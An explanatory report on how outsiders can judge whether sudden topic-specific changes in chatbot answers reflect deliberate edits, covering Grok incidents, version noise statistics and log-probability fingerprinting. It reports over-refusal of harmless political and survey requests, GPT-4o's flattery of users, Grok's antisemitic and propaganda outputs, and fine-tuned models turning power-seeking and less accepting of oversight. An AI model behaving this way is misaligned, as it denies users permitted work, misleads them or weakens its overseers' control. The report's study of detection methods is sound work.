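# Sudden changes in an AI model's answers on one subject as evidence of deliberate intervention

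## What is a sudden, topic-specific shift, and what could have caused it?

In July 2025, an X user asked the chatbot Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation (post reproduced in the Latin Times, 2025). Grok named misinformation. Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer xAI, called this an "idiotic response" and promised a correction. By the next morning, Grok was naming low fertility rates instead, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

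Grok runs on a large language model, a program that learns to continue a passage by training on large amounts of text, and that its developer then trains further to hold a conversation. Such a model's answers change from one release to the next, and sometimes they change while its name stays the same. When the answers change sharply on one subject and little elsewhere, the change looks deliberate, meaning only that someone chose to change the answers on that subject. Outsiders can seldom check, because the company holds the training records and internal instructions. They do have the answers, but how much those prove depends on what else could have caused the change.

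### What counts as a shift

A sudden, topic-specific shift is a change in a system's answers on one subject that is abrupt, narrow and lasting. A tester can measure all three properties. The tester repeatedly gives the system a fixed set of prompts on the subject and turns the replies into numbers, which form a topic series. The change is abrupt if it falls between two neighbouring measurements in that series. The tester also measures control topics, which are subjects the suspected edit should not affect, in the same way. The change is narrow if answers on these topics change much less over the same interval. It is lasting if the new answers recur when the tester repeats the prompts, in fresh conversations and on later days.

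Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) measured something close to this in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*. They asked four families of commercial models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a statement that presented ethnic nationalism as evolutionary biology. The models also rated two control statements, one from textbook evolution and the other a long-refuted theory of inheritance. On Grok's web interface, ratings of the nationalist statement ranged from 10 to 92 between 27 October and 3 November 2025, with a mean of 33.2. Between 8 and 11 November, they ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0. In both periods, ratings of the controls stayed between 95 and 100 for the true statement and between 0 and 5 for the false one.

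Evidence that a shift is sudden, topic-specific and lasting is only as good as the measurements behind it. Scarso and colleagues describe the change as overnight, but they have no measurements between 3 and 8 November, so their data can only place it within about five days. Grok's earlier ratings were also scattered across the scale, and part of the change was that they became more consistent. The two controls, both on settled biology, would miss a wider shift on contested political questions. The web ratings still averaged 71.7 on 23 and 24 November, by then on a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast, but in February 2026 thirteen of fifteen web runs returned a bare 0. To count as lasting, a shift must persist beyond the variation between runs, but it need not be permanent.

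Several things can shift besides a rating. A model may start or stop refusing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused on the web to rate the nationalist statement in all fifteen runs that Scarso and colleagues made, while the later Claude Opus 4.6 rated it 15 without objection. The stance may change, as it did in Grok's answer about Western civilisation. The accuracy may change, or only the length, as when an explained judgement shrinks to a single line. Omissions are the hardest to count, because every sentence that remains may be true, so the tester needs a list, drawn up beforehand, of what a full answer would contain. An average rating can also hide a change in refusals, because it includes only the runs that returned a number. A model could begin to refuse half the time without changing its average rating.

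### The path of a request

The model is one of several parts of a chatbot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a provider can make after release into changes to the model, changes to the system around it, and differences between the places where people use it, such as a chat website and the programming interface (API) through which software calls the model. A request typically passes through the parts in the order below, though designs vary and a filter may check the question as well as the answer.

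A request first reaches the router, which decides which model answers it. The router follows a software rule that an operator can change in minutes. When OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it set the plain name gpt-5.6 to route to one of them, gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A rule that sends medical questions to another model, for example, affects only the questions it classifies as medical. A rule that diverts a share of all traffic, regardless of subject, can still appear as a shift on one subject if the two models differ most there.

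Next the system places the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions in ordinary language, before the user's message. No other part combines quick changes with precise targeting so well. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to soften the effect, then began returning to the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An instruction can also target individual words. Generative AI for Curious People reproduces one that OpenAI wrote for Codex, its programming assistant, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". A vaguer instruction, such as one to be less deferential to the press, would affect a great many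 subjects at once.

Many systems search the web or a store of documents and add what they find to the prompt. An operator can quickly change the list of sources for a single subject. The material in those sources also changes without the operator's involvement. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (July 2025) described how Grok 4 frequently looked up Musk's positions before it replied, for example on the colonisation of Mars. A new post by Musk could therefore change Grok's answer on one topic without anyone at xAI changing the system.

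The model then processes the prompt and any retrieved text using its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it replies. Training sets these weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. OpenAI describes doing this in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

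Training new weights is slow, and its effects are hard to confine to one subject. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the instruction about goblins to training that had effects beyond its target. While training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but as the mentions increased with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI had already begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, when it found the cause, and the habit returned in that model. Deploying existing weights is faster, and took OpenAI about a day in the GPT-4o case.

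The last stage is the output filter, a separate classifier that blocks or replaces what the model has written. Operators can tighten one within hours. On the evening of 8 July 2025, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler, its official account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The wording, quoted in NPR's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself ‘MechaHitler’*, suggests a check on the output. A filter is as narrow as the category or word list it detects. It tends to produce refusals and gaps, and seldom a new opinion. Filtering may also differ by host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filtering that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

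An overnight change in an answer is therefore evidence against fresh training. It is equally consistent with an edit to the prompt, filter, router or retrieval sources and with a switch to weights the company had finished weeks earlier. The last possibility matters because of how providers name their models.

### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. In Anthropic's developer documentation, for example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic also uses undated names for fixed snapshots, so a name without a date isn't necessarily an alias. In 2025 Anthropic wrote in its *Models overview* that it typically moved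 its aliases within a week of a new release. Someone who calls an alias may therefore see its answers change suddenly several days after the announcement that explains the change.

A provider can change the model behind an alias many times. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind deepseek-chat, an alias used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI keeps an alias, chat-latest, for whichever model ChatGPT is using at the time, and warns developers that the snapshot behind it will change regularly. A tester who records only the alias will attribute several models' answers to one model. Using a fixed snapshot avoids this problem, but the provider can still change the prompt, the retrieval or the filter around the same weights.

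Abraham and Bucknall operationally define a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system "without disclosure linking the change to a specific named version and effective date". The definition depends on what the provider has made public, not on the size of the change or the motive for it. When OpenAI updated chat-latest on 6 August 2026, it published a dated changelog entry, so the update was not wholly silent, but the entry did not identify the subjects on which the model's answers would change.

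Models at several companies have changed while keeping the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. It charts examples from a range of hosts, including one change to xAI's grok-4 between July and October 2025 and three to a DeepSeek model on the host Fireworks between June and December. The charts favour services where a change had been found, so they can't be used to estimate how often changes happen. A change also doesn't imply that anyone was targeting a particular subject. At the host Chutes, the words changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model.

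### Four explanations

A jump in a topic series may come from a targeted edit, which is a change someone made to any part of the system in order to alter the answers on that subject. In February 2025, users found that Grok 3 put Donald Trump first when asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. The Decoder reported that xAI added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases. The edit and the shift concerned the same subject, and xAI acknowledged the fix.

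Or the provider may have made a general change on purpose that had an unintended side effect on the subject. For example, OpenAI chose to train a playful personality, and after the launch of GPT-5.1 the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, by OpenAI's count. The rise would have looked remarkably specific to an outsider who tracked those two words. This explanation is the hardest to distinguish from a targeted edit, because the provider did make a deliberate change on a particular date, and perhaps announced it, but didn't intend to affect that subject.

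A third possibility is an accident or an outside cause. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted model. New search results can also change a retrieved answer without any error. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, which also describes an accident. By that account, a code update on 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours, including a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". But The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* dates an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers to 6 July, the day before that update, and treats it as editorial policy. Whether the shift counts as an accident therefore depends in part on whose account one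 accepts, and on whether the question is about the instruction or its results.

Finally, the system may not have changed at all. A model's answers can vary from run to run, even at temperature 0, the setting that should make it pick the most likely word every time. At that setting, Scarso and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the nationalist statement in 6 of 20 runs and gave a number in the other 14. If the runs are independent, a person who asks once in March and once in April has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing an answer turn into a refusal, even if nobody has altered the system. A change in the measurement method can also produce an apparent shift. The three researchers stopped using an intermediary service to call the models because its results differed by up to 10 points from those of the providers' own interfaces.

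These explanations can also be true together. A general update may include one targeted instruction, and a noisy measurement may exaggerate a small but real side effect.

### Deliberate, covert and improper

Here, a shift is deliberate only if a targeted edit caused it, whether or not anyone hid the edit or had the right to make it. Much deliberate work on single subjects is public. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, on the subject of appropriate relationships with teenagers. If later answers to teenagers differ because of that revision, the shift is deliberate, even though OpenAI publicly announced the policy behind it.

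A covert edit is one that the provider does not disclose. Grok 3, for example, had an unannounced instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that after users found it, xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had joined xAI. However, silence alone proves little about the provider's aim. OpenAI also did not announce the flattering version of GPT-4o in advance, and said this was because it had expected a fairly subtle update.

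An edit is improper if it breaks a rule or duty, and a model's answers cannot show whether it did. In May 2025 an xAI employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt, according to The Decoder. Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the addition. The answers would have shifted in the same way if xAI's management had approved the addition.

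## How much do answers on one subject move when nobody has targeted it?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. The two versions gave different answers to 27% of the questions. When the researchers ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

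A changed answer to any one of those questions would have been poor evidence that someone had edited the model on that subject, because more than a quarter of the other answers changed too. Change in answers from one version to the next when nobody has targeted the subject is called version noise, and a suspicious shift has to stand out against it. The noise has four sources. Answers vary when someone repeats a question, when the provider runs the same model on another machine, when a developer trains the same model twice, and when it trains a different one. An outsider can measure the first two with little effort, but the last two are usually larger and much harder to see.

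### Repeated questions to an unchanged model

A language model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and the software running it then picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the pick favours likely words. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely word, but answers can still vary. Graphics processors round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total very slightly, and the order may differ between runs. This usually doesn't change the answer. But when two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

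Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how much answers vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would take more resources or power than its task needs, put each in six wordings, and ran the set twice on 40 configurations of two small open models. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. A second language model classified the replies, but it contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the randomness of the models under test.

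Kaplan also ran one unmodified model on several server instances, and its scores varied by up to about 3 points. Scores from repeated runs on one server vary at least as much, so differences between servers may have added little. A tester can't assume the same of a commercial service. A thousand questions sent in one afternoon may all reach the same group of machines, in which case the tester learns nothing about the others.

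### Prompts near a refusal boundary

Averages over many questions can hide large differences between them. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Even at temperature 0, the label changed between seeds for 5 to 12% of requests. For one model, Larsen traced at least 9 of 81 such changes to the judge alone.

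The unstable requests clustered by subject. On requests about copyrighted material, the most common label applied to only 57% of the replies on average, compared with 99% on requests about self-harm. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and had only 15 about self-harm, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tester who asked about both subjects once in spring and once in summer, using self-harm as the control, could easily find a change only on copyright even if nobody had changed the model.

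If a model refuses a request with probability p, two independent attempts give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 2% when p is 0.99 and 50% when p is 0.5. Repeating the request makes the result more reliable. For the Llama model in Larsen's experiment, a single reply at temperature 1 matched the majority verdict 90.3% of the time. With ten replies, agreement passed 97% even with all the temperatures mixed together.

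A small general change also has a large effect near the boundary, and repetition doesn't help with this. Suppose the model refuses a given request with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is its overall inclination to refuse that request. An update that raises x by 1 for every request moves a subject with a 50% refusal rate to 73%, but moves one at 2% only to 5%. The tester sees a jump on one subject even though the update was equally strong everywhere. Real models won't follow this curve exactly, but any S-shaped curve is steeper in the middle than at the ends.

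### The same recipe, trained twice

Training is also random, because the seed for a training run sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. To isolate the seed's effect, a developer has to train the same model several times and change only the seed. Few do this, because of the cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where models' cognitive biases come from, describes such comparisons as rare and uses three seeds for each model.

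Random seeds barely affect broad averages. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports repeated training runs of a model with 300 million weights, scored by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Across five runs, the standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008. It was nearly as large when only the initial weights varied (0.0076) or only the order of the data varied (0.0072), so a developer who fixes just one of them still sees almost all of the variation.

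Individual behaviours can be far less steady than the average. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three versions of a 35-billion-parameter model went through the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. All three reasoned in Greek at nearly the same length, but the share of replies missing the answer line the prompt asked for ranged from 3% to 41%. The seeds made more difference than any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tried. Anyone comparing the best and worst of these models from outside would have seen a large change in one behaviour and almost none in the language or length of the reasoning, as they would expect from a targeted edit.

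The researchers used only three seeds, and they leave open whether the model's design, which sends each word through only some of its weights, amplified the effect. Kaplan found much less variation between seeds. Fine-tuning one model twice on the same harmful advice lowered its share of acceptable answers by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 with the other. Seed noise evidently depends on what the tester measures, so a small value for one behaviour is weak evidence that it will be small for another.

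Answers on obscure subjects may vary more between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word. The models came to agree more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. The smaller models never returned to close agreement. The study didn't test answers to questions, but the names of minor politicians and small countries are rare content words, so the result suggests that answers about them will vary more.

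### From one release to the next

A new release normally differs from the last in much more than its seed, since the developer has changed the data, the rewards or the instructions for human raters. Chen and colleagues provided an early measurement of the combined effect by comparing the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated, and they took the study as confirmation. Some suspected OpenAI of degrading it to save money, which the company denied.

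Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that the tests made changes in behaviour look like losses of ability. The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its accuracy on primes alone appeared to collapse. In the programming test, the June version had started adding text around its code, and the study's researchers counted that as failure without checking whether the code was right.

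Chen and colleagues revised their study in October 2023, and their new figures support the objection about code. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% to 70%. The result on primes is less clear. The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from the revised test, which is half primes and half composites, so testing only primes can't explain it. The two studies probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy.

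The change on those easier numbers was largely in how GPT-4 answered. The prompt told the model to think step by step, which it did in March. In June it mostly replied with a single word, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6%, against 51.0% in June, so most of the drop is associated with the missing steps. Matei Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the team wasn't alleging deliberate degradation. James Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving.

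A change in formatting habits can disturb results on many subjects at once. In March, GPT-4 followed 99.5% of instructions to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. In June it followed 0.5%, because it capitalised the first letter. A tester whose software looked for the exact lower-case word would have recorded a breakdown on whatever subject the questions covered.

Overall accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change. A negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. On the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips therefore made up between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions, with newly correct answers offsetting any above 4.2%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only 0.8 points, though 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these changes are sampling noise,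 but Chen and colleagues don't report how much for this exam. Even so, a specialty with ten questions on the exam could easily have lost two or three correct answers by chance.

Measurements on newer models are scarcer. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026, two months apart and through the same alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan, who summarises their work, adds that neither they nor other researchers who track deployed models state how small a change their methods could detect. By contrast, ChatLog, an earlier project cited by Chen and colleagues, found that ChatGPT's scores on common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5%. These results differ too much to give a single rate of version noise, so a tester needs a figure for the specific subject and model family.

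### Why more samples do not remove version noise

The layers combine in a way that limits what a larger sample can do. Suppose a tester scores two releases on the same Q questions, asks each question k times, and spreads the work over d separate sessions for each release. If the layers are independent, the difference D between the two average scores has the variance

Var(D) = 2 × [ R² + S²/d + I²/Q + E²/(Q × k) ]

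Here E is the scatter of repeated answers to one question, and S is the variation between sessions, including differences between servers. I stands for how much the answers to individual questions move in different directions from one release to the next, and R for how much the subject as a whole moves, including the effect of the training seed. The factor of 2 appears because both releases contribute noise. Question difficulty cancels out because both releases answer the same questions.

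Only the last term contains k. In an example with 30 questions and one session per release, E is 50 percentage points, as it is for a question equally likely to be answered yes or no. The values for the other layers are invented, with I at 20 points, S at 2 and R at 5. With one answer per question, D has a standard deviation of about 16 points. With a hundred answers per question it falls to about 9, and a million would hardly lower it further. Asking 300 questions, with a hundred answers to each, would bring it to about 8. Almost all of what remains comes from R, which more questions or answers can't reduce.

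A statistically significant difference between two releases is therefore weak evidence of an edit. With Kaplan's 30 questions, a tester could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the acceptable answer 95% of the time, and of 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. Detecting changes half as large would take four times as many questions. But a significant result shows only that the two models differ, and models trained identically except for the random seed may also differ significantly. To call a change unusual, the tester has to compare it with R.

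R is hard to estimate. The provider could measure it directly by retraining a model several times, but an outsider has to infer it from the few earlier releases that nobody suspects of an edit on the subject. Even if eight earlier changes were independent and followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to twice it. The earlier changes also didn't come from a single process, because the developer kept changing its methods. With only one pair of releases and no other subject to compare, an outsider can't statistically separate R from the effect of an edit.

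### Untargeted causes with narrow effects

Some untargeted causes, unlike the noise described so far, push answers on one subject in a consistent direction. They are harder to tell from a deliberate edit because the shift reappears when the measurement is repeated.

Safety-training spillover can change a model's answers on a subject nobody targeted. A developer uses examples to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the model may learn to refuse harmless questions that share some feature with those examples, such as a word or a political setting. This may have happened to GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues found that the share of 100 sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and thought a stronger safety layer was the likely cause. The share of opinion-poll questions it answered also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%. These were ordinary survey questions,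 such as whether the United States would become less important in the world. Spillover would explain this second fall, but so would a decision by OpenAI that the model should stop giving opinions. The refusal that Chen and colleagues quote, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", is consistent with both explanations.

A much larger set of refusals is ambiguous in the same way. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten commercial models from six companies (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). It asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places, five of which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of the requests about those five and 14% of the requests about the others. The gap disappeared when the Board asked for opinions instead, with the models refusing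 41% of the time for both groups.

The difference between the two groups also appeared only in certain models. GPT-5.2 refused flyers and limericks at almost equal rates for the two groups, 24% and 23%, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% for the restrictive places and none for the others. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts and against Xi Jinping in none. When it refused the flyer against Xi, it wrote that it couldn't make one about "any other political leader". The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused.

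Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. If the model had only learned each country's speech laws, it should have treated Taiwan much like Japan. A reluctance learned from material on Chinese politics could have spread to Taiwan, but a deliberate rule about disputes between China and Taiwan would produce the same pattern. The hosting services' optional filters are an unlikely cause because the Board had switched them off. The Board concluded that it could not tell whether the cause was biased training data, interactions between alignment methods, or deliberate restrictions.

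Training data can tilt a model's answers on one subject. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large public collection of training text matched media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. They then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, further on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. A developer could therefore change what its model says about the Chinese government by adding a new batch of web pages, without having China in mind.

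Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. When human annotators compared answers to the same question in Chinese and another language, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the media were less free. That last result is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge on the political science site Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect, though they used an older and smaller model than those in commercial use. The governments did choose what their media published, but according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers found no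 evidence that any of them did so to influence chatbots.

The Oversight Board and Waight and colleagues' comparison of languages both found differences between subjects or languages, but neither measured change over time. The differences may have existed since the models' first release. They can still look like a shift if a tester asks in English one month and in Chinese the next, or replaces a question about Japan with one about Thailand.

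Web search can change a model's answers on only one subject, because answers on most subjects don't depend on recent pages. Musk's posts could have had this effect on Grok 4. A tester can often tell whether search caused a change by saving the retrieved pages with each answer or repeating the prompts with search switched off.

Faults in the infrastructure are less predictable. A routing error that affects only long requests, for example, will show up on whichever subjects people discuss by pasting in long documents. The fault may also lie in the tester's own tools. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and its rate of exact answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one March example, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the program couldn't read the format and returned an error. The Oversight Board lost 476 of its 14,000 requests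 to technical failures, and checked that these didn't cluster in a way that could affect the results. Without that check, a tester whose software records errors as refusals might mistake a busy server for censorship.

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's answers on very different subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational. Kaplan, who recounts this result, found a narrower effect after fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions, some or all with subtly harmful answers. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score didn't change, but the models became clearly more inclined to seek resources and power for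 themselves and less willing to accept human oversight. Someone who noticed only those two changes might conclude that a person had intended them, even though the training was about medicine.

Changes like these can also stay hidden until something else in the system changes. When three-quarters of the medical answers in training were harmful, one of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, gave harmful answers to only 2% of new medical questions if it reasoned before replying. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave harmful answers to 42%. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a provider could suddenly expose a shift of that size without retraining the model or intending to change its medical answers.

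## How can an outsider tell that a model has been changed under the same name?

When a provider changes a model without announcing it, outsiders can only look for evidence in its outputs. A fingerprint test compares a system's outputs on the same prompts at two times, to see whether they differ by more than they would if nothing had changed. The prompts don't have to relate to the suspected subject. The tester also doesn't need to know how much answers usually change between releases, because the test only checks whether the system is still the same. It can show that something changed and roughly when, but not what changed or why.

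### One letter in, one token out

The cheapest fingerprint test uses log probabilities. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Some services return log probabilities for the most likely tokens along with the reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Timothée Chauvin and three colleagues, presents a test based on these values.

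The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The service returns the token it picked, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. The tester repeats the request N times, and later collects a second batch of N replies in the same way. If a candidate is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The tester then averages each token's log probability within each batch and computes the mean absolute distance between the two sets of averages:

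S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the earlier and later batches, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared in either. Suppose there are only two, "It" and "Hello". If the average for "It" falls from −0.9 to −1.2 and the average for "Hello" rises from −1.6 to −1.5, then S = (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

S is rarely zero even when nobody has changed the model, because log probabilities fluctuate slightly from run to run. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than these fluctuations would explain. The tester pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, and recomputes S, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one. If nothing changed between the batches, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so its S should not be unusually large.

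Even the one-letter prompt "x" can reveal a change, because fine-tuning typically adjusts all of a model's weights. Training on one subject therefore slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow an unrelated prompt. The researchers tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest did only about 1% better than "x".

To measure how small a change the method can detect, they built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Some variants had extra training on 1 to 512 conversations. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original model with a changed one gives a higher S (or its equivalent) than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect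 test would score 1.

Log-probability tracking scored 0.915. A test that tracks accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878, and the method from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compares longer replies, scored 0.670. The 95% confidence intervals for log probabilities (0.864 to 0.958) and algebra (0.802 to 0.944) overlap widely, so the lead over the algebra test is uncertain. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring of one model at one host would cost about $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

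All three methods performed poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one small model, a single training step with LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Someone adjusting a model's answers on one subject might well choose LoRA to save money. But an edit strong enough to change those answers would probably move the weights much further than a single step does.

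### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then sent the prompt every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

Because nobody could say which changes were real, the researchers set a strict rule for raising an alarm. Every hour, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 samples. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical candidate token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, a much larger movement than the benchmark required. The ability to detect one step of training in the laboratory therefore doesn't carry over to the field study. The rule could also miss a change that a provider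 rolled out gradually over a week, since neighbouring days would differ only a little.

The true number of changes may therefore be well above 37, but the study has no ground truth to show whether the changes it detected were real or whether it missed others. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

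Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. These models also accounted for about three-quarters of the monitoring time, judging by the totals for each provider. Even allowing for that, they had roughly one suspected change per endpoint per year, compared with one every four years for closed models. A user who picks an open model because its weights are fixed and public can't assume that a commercial host will serve it unchanged.

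None of the alarms came from OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers observed those endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, and at the overall rate of 0.86 changes a year, they would have expected about six changes. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference if the changes were independent. However, an endpoint whose log probabilities fluctuate more needs a bigger change to set off the alarm, so the result doesn't prove that OpenAI changed nothing. Between June and December 2025, GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure had one suspected change, while OpenAI's own endpoint for the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o had none.

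### Tests that need only the text

Most services don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered returned them. A provider can also make the cheap version of the test impossible by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

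Model Equality Testing needs only the text of the replies. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues gave a model 25 short fragments of Wikipedia in five languages and asked it to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They compared two continuations of the same fragment by counting the positions at which both had the same token. The test then combines three averages:

D = (matches within batch 1) + (matches within batch 2) − 2 × (matches between the batches)

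If both batches come from the same system, replies match across batches about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. A large D suggests that the systems differ, and a permutation test can again give the p-value. The tester can produce the first batch by running the published weights if the model is open, but for a closed model it has to come from the same service at an earlier date.

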